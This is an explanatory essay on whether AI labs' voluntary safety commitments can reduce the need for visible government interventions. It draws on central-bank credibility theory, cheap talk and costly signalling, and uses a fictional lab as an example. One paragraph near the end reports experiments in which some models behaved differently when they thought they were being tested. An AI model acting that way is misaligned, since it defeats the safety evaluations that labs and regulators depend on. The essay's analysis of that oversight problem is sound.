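# Can voluntary safety commitments by AI labs reduce the need for repeated visible interventions?

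## What would it mean for safety promises to replace interventions?

AI labs are the companies that build large general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a number of smaller or newer firms. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Since 2023, most of the leading labs have published promises about how they will handle the dangers of their frontier models. They promise to test a new model before release, guard it against theft and, in some cases, hold it back if it proves too dangerous. A voluntary commitment is a public promise of this kind that no law required the lab to make. Many labs have also gathered their promises into a safety framework, a published policy that defines dangerous levels of capability and sets out what the lab will do when a model reaches one.

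A visible intervention is a public act, aimed at a particular case, that changes what a lab does. For example, a government can order a lab to delay a release, a prosecutor can open an investigation, or a chief executive can announce that training has stopped.

The substitution claim is that if outsiders believe a lab's commitments, fewer visible interventions are needed to reach a given level of safety. The comparison is at the same level of safety, so a country where nobody intervenes and the models are dangerous is no evidence for the claim.

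The UK government once came close to a policy of letting safety promises replace legislation. In February 2024 it wrote in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that it would consider new legislation only if it doubted that everyone involved would properly implement the voluntary measures and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Whether ministers proposed a law would therefore depend partly on how much officials trusted the labs' promises. The government did not expect this to last, because it thought every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems. It also warned that competition between labs might conflict with the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to govern if many more firms built such systems.

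### What counts as an intervention

Governments intervene through orders, investigations and emergency laws. The Biden administration, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, to make AI companies disclose information. *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach at the time. It also describes quieter influence under President Trump. His administration had not invoked the Act, but the companies still felt they needed his goodwill. The White House denied that it had approved or disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Private pressure can change a lab's plans as surely as an order can, but outsiders cannot count it, so a drop in visible interventions may mean only that officials have switched to private pressure.

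Outside pressure comes from people with no legal authority over the lab, such as employees, customers, campaigners and investors. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and this intervention led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) presents the case as a warning, because Google withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

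A lab's own leaders intervene visibly when they halt work on a model and say so in public, and several labs have promised to do this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares such promises. It was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it quotes Meta's commitment to stop developing any model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. If Meta ever did so, keeping its promise would add a visible intervention. A lab that never halts anything, meanwhile, may be very safe or may be ignoring its own policy. The claim that promises can replace interventions therefore makes most sense for interventions by governments and outsiders.

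### What the labs have promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a joint set of pledges to the Biden White House. Eight more followed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

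Both groups accepted the same eight commitments, with small differences of wording. Each company would have staff and outside experts attack its new models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming. These tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, and whether a model could copy itself. The company would share information about risks with other firms and with governments. It would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could run elsewhere. It would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each major new model's abilities and limits. It would also study societal harms such as bias, and develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

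The two texts cover different models. The model-specific promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July text, apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a lab that only matched GPT-4 had no obligations under them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compares a new model with the same company's previous best, which makes more sense for firms such as Adobe that were not at the frontier.

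The eight commitments are promises to look for problems, to report and to protect, but none is a promise to stop. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early commentary on the July pledges, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect release decisions, or how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A lab could test a model, find a serious problem, report it and still release the model without breaking the letter of the commitments.

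The companies and the White House both presented the pledges as temporary. In both texts the companies "intend" them to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House described them in July as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and in September as a bridge to government action. This was a narrow version of the substitution claim, in which promises would stand in for regulation while officials wrote the rules, and it had no provision for the rules never arriving. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the pledges would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, was reporting that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*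 (2026) raised the concern that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

American officials have continued to collect promises of this kind. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreements to let a federal centre test their models before release. The Next Web reported that the companies can leave these agreements at any time and that the centre has no authority to delay or block a release.

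A second group of pledges came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the large American labs, as well as Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. By METR's count, four more have since joined. The text, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House pledges in one important way. Each organisation promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it chose them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not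 keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

That is a promise to stop, but the lab controls almost all of its terms. The lab sets the thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it announces the change and gives reasons. It may also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. Unlike the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments do not tie their duration to regulation.

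A lab uses its safety framework to turn general promises into a procedure. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when METR compared the frameworks and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the lab sets out | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose a severe risk and call for new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures against theft of the model | 11 |
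| Deployment mitigations | Limits on who can use the model and what it will help with | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the lab will stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the lab will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the lab tests | 9 |
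| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside or outside the lab | 12 |
| Updating | How the lab will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies, then, had planned for revising their policies, and eight had set conditions for halting development.

In the version of its Preparedness Framework that METR examined, OpenAI tracks a few areas of danger, including biological and chemical weapons, and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient. For a "Critical" model, it also requires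 safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Safety frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one, though each developer still describes its own approach to the thresholds.

### Three reasons why interventions might become rarer

Suppose a fictional lab, Larkfield, is about to release a model called Larkfield 4. Larkfield has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that would give a novice real help until its safeguards work. For earlier models, the national regulator ordered a public delay and ran its own tests. This time it does nothing. Apart from causes unrelated to the promise, such as a court ruling that strips the regulator of its powers, this could have happened in three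 ways.

Larkfield may simply have behaved well. It ran the tests, found that the model did help novices, added filters, paid outside experts to try to defeat them, and released the model six weeks late. The regulator had nothing to correct. An official who could see all this but had never heard of the promise would also have left Larkfield alone.

Officials usually cannot see all of this, though, because the tests happen in private. If Larkfield deserved to be believed, a suspicious regulator would have ordered the delay, repeated the tests and found nothing wrong. A regulator who believed Larkfield would have saved both of them three months without making the public less safe.

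The regulator may also have been wrong to trust Larkfield. In that case, Larkfield was behind schedule, spent a weekend on the tests instead of a month, and published the same reassuring summary. The regulator again didn't intervene, so the number of interventions is still zero, but a dangerous model is now on the market.

A drop in interventions supports the claim that safety promises can replace them if the lab behaved well or people had good reason to trust it, but not if that trust was misplaced, because the missing interventions were then still needed. This makes the claim hard to test, since well-founded and misplaced trust look the same from outside on the day of release and may continue to do so until something goes wrong. Counting orders and investigations cannot settle the question without some knowledge of what the lab did.

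There is some evidence that even modest promises can reduce demand for rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made American voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business in 2019, Malhotra explained that firms may regulate themselves to signal that tougher rules are unnecessary. The experiments concern pollution and measure what people wanted, so they don't show whether AI labs deserve trust. But they do make it hard to treat falling demand for intervention as proof that the labs' promises are good.

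Even when a lab behaves well, its promise may not be the cause. Larkfield might have tested carefully because it feared the regulator. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, an article on the US Federal Trade Commission, makes this argument about Congress and the agencies it oversees. Hearings and investigations are expensive, so Congress uses them sparingly, and the better the threat of them (the "club behind the door") works, the less often anyone sees them. Observers then mistake the lack of hearings for a lack of control. Wildeford thinks voluntary commitments depend on the same kind of threat, because a company that makes one knows that the government and the public are watching and that backsliding may bring outrage and government action. If he is right, promises can let a government use its powers less often, but it still needs to have them.

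### Who wants fewer interventions

The case for fewer interventions is partly that they take time and money. Investigations occupy officials and engineers, and a delayed product earns nothing. Reviews can also grow. Wildeford points to the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full environmental reviews can take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects that environmentalists want. A lab that cannot predict when a regulator will step in also cannot plan around it. Each public fight also uses up some of legislators' attention and goodwill, so a government that has fought over small cases may have little of either left for a large one.

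*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper that models regulators, boycotts and corporate self-regulation together, finds that the possibility of self-regulation lowers administrative costs but also leads to delays. If the same holds for AI safety promises, and the danger grows in the meantime, the delay could easily do more harm than the savings are worth.

Others welcome visible interventions for their effects on observers. An order against one lab shows the rest what the government considers unacceptable, deters them from trying it, and assures the public that someone is paying attention. The best evidence for such effects comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about facilities that had broken its rules, using a cutoff to choose which cases to publicise. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson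 (2020) used the near-random variation around that cutoff to measure the effect on other facilities. They improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. Each press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

It is uncertain whether anything like this holds for AI. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared costly reactions from their workers, and AI labs may not face the same pressure. There are also far fewer frontier labs than workplaces, so each public rebuke has fewer firms to influence. But if a rebuke to one lab does make the others more careful, a promise that spares Larkfield the rebuke also removes a reason for its rivals to take more care. A fair test of the claim that promises can replace interventions has to count that loss.

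## How can a believed promise reduce the need to act?

Economists have worked this question out most fully for monetary policy. Much of what a central bank wants happens because people expect it. If employers and shopkeepers expect prices to rise by 2% over the coming year, they set wages and prices accordingly, and inflation stays close to 2% with little effort from the bank. If they expect 10%, the bank may have to raise interest rates until it causes a recession. A central bank whose promises people believe therefore needs to act less, but it also has reasons to break those promises.

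### Why good plans fall apart

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used a flood plain to show how a government can make a sensible decision at every step and still end up with a bad result. Suppose the government wants nobody to build there and announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere, and the government would get what it wanted without spending anything. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders can work this out in advance, so they build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

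Economists call this time inconsistency, where the plan that was best to announce is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. Even intelligent, well-meaning and far-sighted officials can face this problem. The government made the announcement to influence the builders, but by the time it has to act, they have already made their decisions. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once a company has invented a drug, the public would gain if anyone could make it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

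A central bank can be tempted to create more inflation than people expect. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect, so higher inflation than that makes labour cheaper in real terms. Firms then hire, and unemployment falls for a while. But people understand the bank's incentives, so they expect the extra inflation and build it into their wages. The country ends up with high inflation and no more jobs than it would have had with stable prices.

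Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules instead of choosing the best action each time. They wanted the rules to be hard to change quickly and simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) treats time inconsistency as a problem in many kinds of policy, including taxes.

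### What can reputation enforce?

No such law backs an AI lab's voluntary promises or those of many central banks. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) asked how far the fear of losing people's trust could replace one.

In their model, the public forms an expectation of inflation in each period, πᵉ, and the central bank then chooses the actual rate, π. The bank wants to keep this cost as low as possible:

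cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation above what people expected, such as lower unemployment or a lighter burden of government debt. The weights a and b measure how much each matters.

If the bank has made no promise, it takes people's expectations as given and raises inflation to π = b/a, where a little more would do as much harm as good. The public can do the same calculation and expects b/a, so the inflation surprises nobody and the bank's loss is b²/2a. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be zero.

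But once the bank has persuaded people to expect zero inflation, it could do even better by breaking its word and choosing b/a, because the surprise would bring a net benefit of b²/2a. Barro and Gordon call this gain the "temptation".

Barro and Gordon assume that if the bank breaks its word, people distrust it for one period and then trust it again. During that period people expect inflation of b/a and the bank delivers it, which causes a loss of b²/2a. The bank gives next period's losses less weight than today's. This weight is the discount factor q, a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9, a loss next period counts for 90% of the same loss today. The discounted loss, which they call "enforcement", is therefore qb²/2a. Because q is less than 1, enforcement is smaller than the temptation. The bank would therefore break a promise of zero inflation, and people don't believe the promise because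 they know this.

A promise of low but positive inflation is different. If the bank promises some rate π, the gain from breaking the promise falls to (a/2)(b/a − π)², because people already expect some inflation and the surprise is smaller. The loss from distrust falls too, to q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²], but more slowly at first. The lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is the one at which the two are equal:

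π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With a = b = 1 and q = 0.9, this is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. The units are arbitrary, so this means about a twentieth of the inflation that a bank with no credibility would produce, not inflation of 5%.

| Inflation promised | Temptation | Enforcement | Cost per period if kept | Would people believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0 | No |
| 0.02 | 0.480 | 0.450 | 0.0002 | No |
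| 0.053 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.0014 | Yes, just |
| 0.20 | 0.320 | 0.432 | 0.02 | Yes |

A moderate promise can therefore be credible where an absolute one is not, and in this example it gives up very little. The loss per period is 0.0014, against 0.5 for a bank that nobody trusts. The lowest credible rate is higher for a less patient bank. With q at 0.5, it is a third of the rate under a bank that nobody trusts.

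The result that a promise of zero inflation isn't credible depends on people forgiving the bank after one period. If they distrusted it for two, the loss from breaking the promise would be 0.45 + 0.405 = 0.855, well above the temptation of 0.5, and the promise would be credible. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way of determining how long distrust would last. An absolute promise can therefore be credible, but only if people would distrust whoever broke it for longer than one period.

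The temptation is also stronger in a war or a recession, when the bank has more to gain from surprise inflation and may care less about the future. Barro and Gordon find that the best credible rule then allows higher inflation in emergencies and, in return, in normal times keeps inflation lower than people expect. This lower inflation can cause a recession, but it is how the bank earns the trust it will need in an emergency.

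### How trust spares the bank from acting

Barro and Gordon's model explains when people will believe a promise, but the bank in the model chooses inflation every period whether or not people believe its promise. Exchange rates show more clearly how belief can make action unnecessary.

A government that adopts a target zone promises to keep its currency within a band, with the central bank selling the currency when it reaches the top and buying it when it reaches the bottom. Krugman (1991), in *Target Zones and Exchange Rate Dynamics*, showed that this promise also affects the price inside the band. The price of a currency depends partly on underlying conditions, such as the supply of money, and partly on where traders think the price is going. When a currency is near the top of a band that traders trust, they know it has more room to fall than to rise. They become less keen to hold it, so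 the price drops away from the edge before the central bank has done anything. The reverse happens near the bottom.

The effect can be large. Krugman (1987) calculated its size in *Trigger Strategies and Price Dynamics in Equity and Foreign Exchange Markets*, using roughly realistic figures and a band extending 10% either side of a central rate.

| Traders' belief that the bank will defend the band | How far underlying conditions must move before the bank has to act | Time for which there is an even chance that no action is needed |
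|---|---|---|
| No band | 10% (where the edges would be) | About 10 weeks |
| Even chance | 16% | About 6 months |
| Certainty | 34% | More than 2 years |

If the central bank is fully trusted, it can probably wait more than two years before it has to act. Krugman called this quiet period the "target zone honeymoon". With half the trust, the bank gets much less than half the benefit, because the quiet period grows by less than four months instead of nearly two years. If something similar holds for AI, a lab's promises may save officials very little work when officials only half believe them.

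Krugman also saw that politicians could abuse the honeymoon, because they would get a stable currency immediately and the drawbacks would come much later. He suspected that markets in 1987 had overestimated politicians' willingness to act. For a time, misplaced trust would have kept the currency as steady as well-founded trust. But when a currency reaches the edge of a band that traders only partly believe in, they find out whether the central bank will defend it, and the exchange rate jumps one way or the other.

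The evidence for the fully trusted band is mixed. In theory, a currency in such a band should spend a disproportionate amount of time near the edges. Economists tested this on the European Monetary System, which limited movements between European currencies from 1979, and several found the currencies clustering in the middle. One explanation was that traders doubted the band would hold, especially near the edges, where they thought governments might move it instead of defending it. Another was that central banks often intervened well inside the band, so it did not spare them much intervention. Honohan, in *The European Monetary System and the Theory of Target Zones*, disputes the finding itself. Each currency had limits against several others, and he reports that accounting for all of them overturns the result.

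Whoever is right about the clustering, the events of 1992 are hard to reconcile with perfect credibility. Market data from 1991 suggested that the system had never been more credible, but in September 1992 Britain and Italy had to leave it after speculators sold huge amounts of pounds and lire. Over the following year speculators attacked every European currency with a fixed rate except the Dutch guilder and the Austrian schilling.

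Central bankers have made a similar argument about interest rates. In his lecture *Monetary Policy* (2005), Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, illustrated it with Diego Maradona's second goal against England in the 1986 World Cup, for which the Argentine footballer ran 60 yards past five players. King asked, "How can you beat five players by running in a straight line?" (quoted in Central Banking's *Mervyn King and the invisible hand*). He answered that the defenders reacted to what they expected Maradona to do. They thought he would swerve, moved to stop him, and left the middle open.

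In King's comparison, Maradona is the central bank and the straight line is an interest rate that hardly changes. When the economy is growing too fast, investors expect the bank to raise its rate, so the longer-term rates that companies and home buyers pay go up before the bank acts. That slows spending, so the bank may need a smaller rise or none. In *Reliable partners* (Broadbent, 2022), another Bank of England policymaker describes this as "putting less burden on the policy rate".

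Maradona could run straight only because he was good at swerving. If the defenders had known he couldn't swerve, they would have stayed where they were. Investors likewise do the bank's work only while they believe it will change its rate if they don't. The comparison is imperfect because Maradona fooled the defenders about where he was going, while investors who correctly understand the bank's policy are not fooled. King used Maradona's first goal, a punch into the net, to make a different point. According to MercoPress' *Maradona skills and inflation expectations* (2005), he likened it to the old "mystery and mystique" of central banking and called it unexpected and time-inconsistent.

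### Two promises of unlimited action

On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised to stop the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. Exactly a year later, the European Central Bank (ECB) set out a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it could buy the bonds of euro countries in trouble. Both banks said they would buy as much as it took, and each could create the money to do so, but the results were very different.

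| | ECB bond-buying programme | Swiss franc floor |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Investors feared that the euro would break up, and charged Spain and Italy high interest | Investors bought francs for safety, which hurt Swiss exporters |
| Promise | To buy government bonds of one to three years' maturity, with no limit set in advance, if the country accepted a reform programme | To buy foreign currency without limit to keep the euro at 1.20 francs or more |
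| Purchases | None | About 188 billion francs in 2012, none in 2013, about 26 billion in 2014 |
| Outcome | Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from over 7.5% in July 2012 to about 5.3% at the end of the year | The bank abandoned the floor on 15 January 2015, and the euro fell to about one franc that day |

Spanish and Italian borrowing costs started to fall after the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said in London on 26 July 2012 that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bond-buying programme that would back his promise did not yet exist. The ECB had already bought more than €200 billion of government bonds under an earlier programme, which it had described as limited and temporary, but this had not ended the crisis. Draghi's promise was more open-ended, and the ECB never had to spend any money on it. Other measures may have helped, including a new European rescue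 fund that opened in October 2012. No country ever applied for the bond purchases, so nobody knows how the ECB would have behaved if one had. The head of Germany's central bank opposed the new programme, and the EU's highest court did not confirm that it was lawful until June 2015.

The Swiss floor also held for a time without intervention. The Swiss National Bank's foreign currency purchases in 2012 were worth more than a quarter of Switzerland's annual output, but from that autumn until December 2014 it bought nothing to defend the floor. The timing suggests that the Swiss benefited from the ECB's promise, which made investors less anxious to get out of euros. Then the ECB moved towards large bond purchases of a different kind, intended to raise inflation across the euro area, and the euro weakened. To hold the floor, the Swiss bank would have had to keep buying with no foreseeable end.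 On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, was still calling the floor the cornerstone of Swiss monetary policy. Three days later the bank abandoned it, and it lost about 23 billion francs that year, largely on its foreign currency.

The outcomes differed largely because the two banks faced different pressures. Investors were selling Spanish bonds partly because they expected other investors to sell. Once they believed that the ECB would step in, they had less reason to sell, so the ECB had less need to act. The pressure on the franc came increasingly from a real and growing gap between Swiss and euro-area monetary policy. Trust in the floor could not close that gap, so it delayed the Swiss bank's purchases for two years but did not make them unnecessary.

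The two banks also had different incentives to break their promises. The ECB's promise was sweeping, but the collapse of the euro would have been disastrous for the ECB itself, so investors had good reason to expect it to keep its promise. Each purchase the Swiss bank made added to its possible losses and made abandoning its promise more attractive. A sweeping promise can be credible if the promiser will still want to keep it when the time comes.

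### Do AI labs fit the model?

In Barro and Gordon's terms, Larkfield, the fictional lab, is the central bank, and its regulator is the public. Both would prefer careful testing and no orders. But a regulator that trusts Larkfield enough to leave a release alone also gives it the chance to skip the tests. Without a law, the prospect of closer supervision next time discourages Larkfield from skipping them.

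So far, the comparison fits reasonably well, and it suggests that labs should be wary of promising too much. The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments is the AI equivalent of promising zero inflation. Officials might find it easier to believe Larkfield if it promised to delay each release by up to sixty days for outside testing, because it would give up less by keeping that promise. But while slightly higher inflation does only slightly more harm, a sixty-day delay may do no good at all in the case people worry about most, where the model should never be released.

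A bigger difference is that belief can help make a central bank's promise come true. When people expect 2% inflation, they behave in ways that produce it, but expecting Larkfield 4 to be safe does not make it any safer. Trust changes only what the regulator does. The labs themselves may be a partial exception, since a lab that trusts its rivals to be careful has less reason to cut corners to keep up.

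This is partly because central banks and labs promise different things. The ECB promised to act, and because people believed it, it didn't have to. A lab promises to restrain itself so that someone else, usually a government, won't have to act. Barro and Gordon also assume that the central bank wants what the public wants, and that surprise inflation benefits both. But if Larkfield skips its tests, it gets most of the benefit and other people bear most of the risk. When a central bank cheats, it causes a period of high inflation, after which people can adjust, but if a lab's model helps someone start an epidemic, no later loss of trust can undo the harm.

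Krugman's target zone fits better if the government plays the role of the central bank. Suppose the government says it will block any model that gives novices real help with biological weapons, and labs believe it. They will design and test their models to stay well short of giving such help, and the government will rarely have to block one. This is close to Wildeford's view that voluntary commitments work because of the threat of government action behind them. The government's promise then does most to reduce interventions, and the labs' own commitments help by showing how they intend to stay within the limit.

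However, the government's threat could have the flood-plain problem. Blocking a model before release may be easy, but once millions of people and businesses depend on it, officials may prefer to accept a few new safeguards and let it stay in use. A lab that foresees this has a reason to release its model early so that it becomes hard to remove, just as builders had a reason to put up houses before the levees.

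#### What if nobody can see a breach?

Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank can't break its promise on inflation for long without people noticing. But labs run most of their safety tests in private, so outsiders may never learn that a lab cut them short.

In the version of Barro and Gordon's model above, people always notice when the bank breaks its word. Suppose instead that they notice only one time in three. The expected punishment for cheating then falls to a third, which the formula captures if q falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The lowest credible rate of inflation rises from about 0.05 to about 0.54, more than half of what a bank with no credibility would produce. Reputation now enforces much less, even though the bank is as patient as before and people punish it just as severely when they catch it.

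People can also punish the wrong party. Barro and Gordon consider a case where inflation depends partly on events outside the bank's control, and people can't tell how much was the bank's fault. If people withdrew their trust whenever inflation went above a certain level, they would sometimes punish an honest bank for bad luck, which makes very long punishments less attractive. For AI labs, the obvious equivalent of high inflation is an accident, but accidents are a poor guide to behaviour, since even a careful lab may have one and years without one don't show that a lab is careful.

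Labs also make breaches hard to recognise when they define their promises vaguely. Anyone can compare an inflation rate with a 2% target, but deciding whether a lab's safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk takes judgement, and usually the lab itself is the judge. Kydland and Prescott had much simpler rules in mind.

Even precise promises can cause confusion if they come with conditions. In 2013 the Bank of England said that it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment had fallen below 7%. As Broadbent recalls, many people took this to mean that rates would go up as soon as unemployment fell below that level. When they didn't, one member of parliament compared the bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". Safety frameworks contain many similar conditions. Someone who reads that a lab will pause at a dangerous level of capability unless it has adequate safeguards may remember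 only that it promised to pause. The public could then stop trusting the lab even though it kept its word, or go on trusting it to pause in cases where it never promised to.

Market interest rates have become less sensitive to economic news, and Broadbent also worries that this may be partly because investors have got used to waiting for central banks to tell them what will happen, though he calls this only a conjecture. Regulators could similarly get used to relying on what labs tell them. If they do, they may stop hiring people who can test a model themselves, and will then be poorly placed to step in when a lab lets them down.

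Finally, a lab may not know whether its own model is safe. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points to experiments in which some models behaved differently when they had reason to think they were being tested. The researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results don't show how common this is in ordinary use. Prices don't change because statisticians are collecting them, but if AI models sometimes behave better during tests, a lab could run every test it promised, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model.

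## What makes an AI lab's promise believable?

If Larkfield promises to test its models carefully, the regulator learns very little, because a careless lab could make the same promise. The regulator needs some reason to think that Larkfield is sincere, or that it would lose too much by breaking the promise, whatever its intentions.

### When words are enough

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check or enforce, but people can still learn from them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects both. The closer their preferences are, the more the receiver can learn. If they want exactly the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns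 nothing useful (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk* lecture notes).

Labs and regulators usually have partly conflicting interests. Suppose Larkfield has privately scored the danger of its new model from 0 to 100, and the regulator thinks every score equally likely. The regulator wants to delay the release by one day for each point. Larkfield is fairly responsible and wants a delay ten days shorter than that. Each side minds a delay that is too long as much as one that is too short. If the regulator believed the reported score, Larkfield would report ten points too few. The regulator would expect this and add ten points, so Larkfield would report twenty too few, and so on. The regulator therefore can't believe any exact score.

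A vaguer statement can be believable. Larkfield can honestly say whether the score is above or below 70. If it says below, the regulator orders a delay of 35 days, which suits the average score between 0 and 70. If it says above, the regulator orders 85 days. With a score of exactly 70, Larkfield would want 60 days, so it would be equally unhappy with either order. It prefers 35 days with a lower score and 85 with a higher one, so it has no reason to lie. But if Larkfield wanted a delay at least 25 days shorter than the regulator did, even this vaguer statement would not be believable, and the regulator would learn nothing from it.

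A lab's unsupported word is more believable on subjects where its interests match the regulator's. Larkfield and the regulator both want to stop thieves from copying its model, so Larkfield's assurances about security deserve some belief, although it may still want to spend less on security than the public would like. Its assurance that the model is ready for sale deserves less belief, because Larkfield profits from selling it.

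Few statements by labs are pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A lab's published test results fall between the two, because an employee might expose a false report but outsiders can't check most of what a report contains.

### Binding oneself

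A lab whose interests differ greatly from the regulator's can still make a believable promise if it first changes its own incentives. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so isn't enough, because any buyer could say the same. But if he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, paying more would cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, and he only has to show the seller the bet to be believed.

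Schelling saw that companies depend on the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among their legal privileges, because nobody would lend money to a company they couldn't sue. An AI lab that makes a voluntary promise usually gives the public no such right, so it has to find some other way to bind itself.

A promise is harder to make believable when people can't see whether it has been kept. Schelling's examples include a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", which nobody can measure. His solution is to write the agreement in terms of something visible, even if it isn't what anyone really cares about, much as employers pay salesmen for sales because they can't observe effort. Larkfield could promise to give a named outside team thirty days with each new model instead of promising to test it "thoroughly". The regulator could easily check that, but Larkfield could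 keep the promise without giving the team useful access.

Schelling also warned that loopholes weaken a commitment if the other side can see them. In his house-sale example, the seller could offer the third party to the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it, which would release the buyer from his commitment. A commitment is therefore weak if someone who can cancel it is willing to do so.

### Four kinds of cost

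A costly signal is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off, or will if the sender backs down. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. The four kinds come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021), an international relations study.

| Signal | When the lab pays | Example | How costly is it really? |
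|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Promising in public not to release a model that exceeds its own risk thresholds | Cheap, unless outsiders notice a breach and punish it |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Building facilities to test its models | Real money, but a lab can build the facilities and ignore the results |
| Instalment costs | Over time, for as long as it keeps its word | Withholding a finished model from general sale | Potentially very expensive, and more so each month |
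| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back by its later conduct | Investing in models whose workings people can inspect | Modest for a lab that uses the work to make better models, higher for one that doesn't |

How much a lab gives up to keep a promise matters less than whether keeping it would hurt a careless lab more than a careful one. If Larkfield and a careless rival each gave a billion dollars to charity, the regulator would learn that both had money, but not which was careful. Letting outsiders examine their test records would be more informative, because the rival might lose its reputation while Larkfield would lose very little. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators can use this kind of reasoning to identify the signals most closely tied to good conduct.

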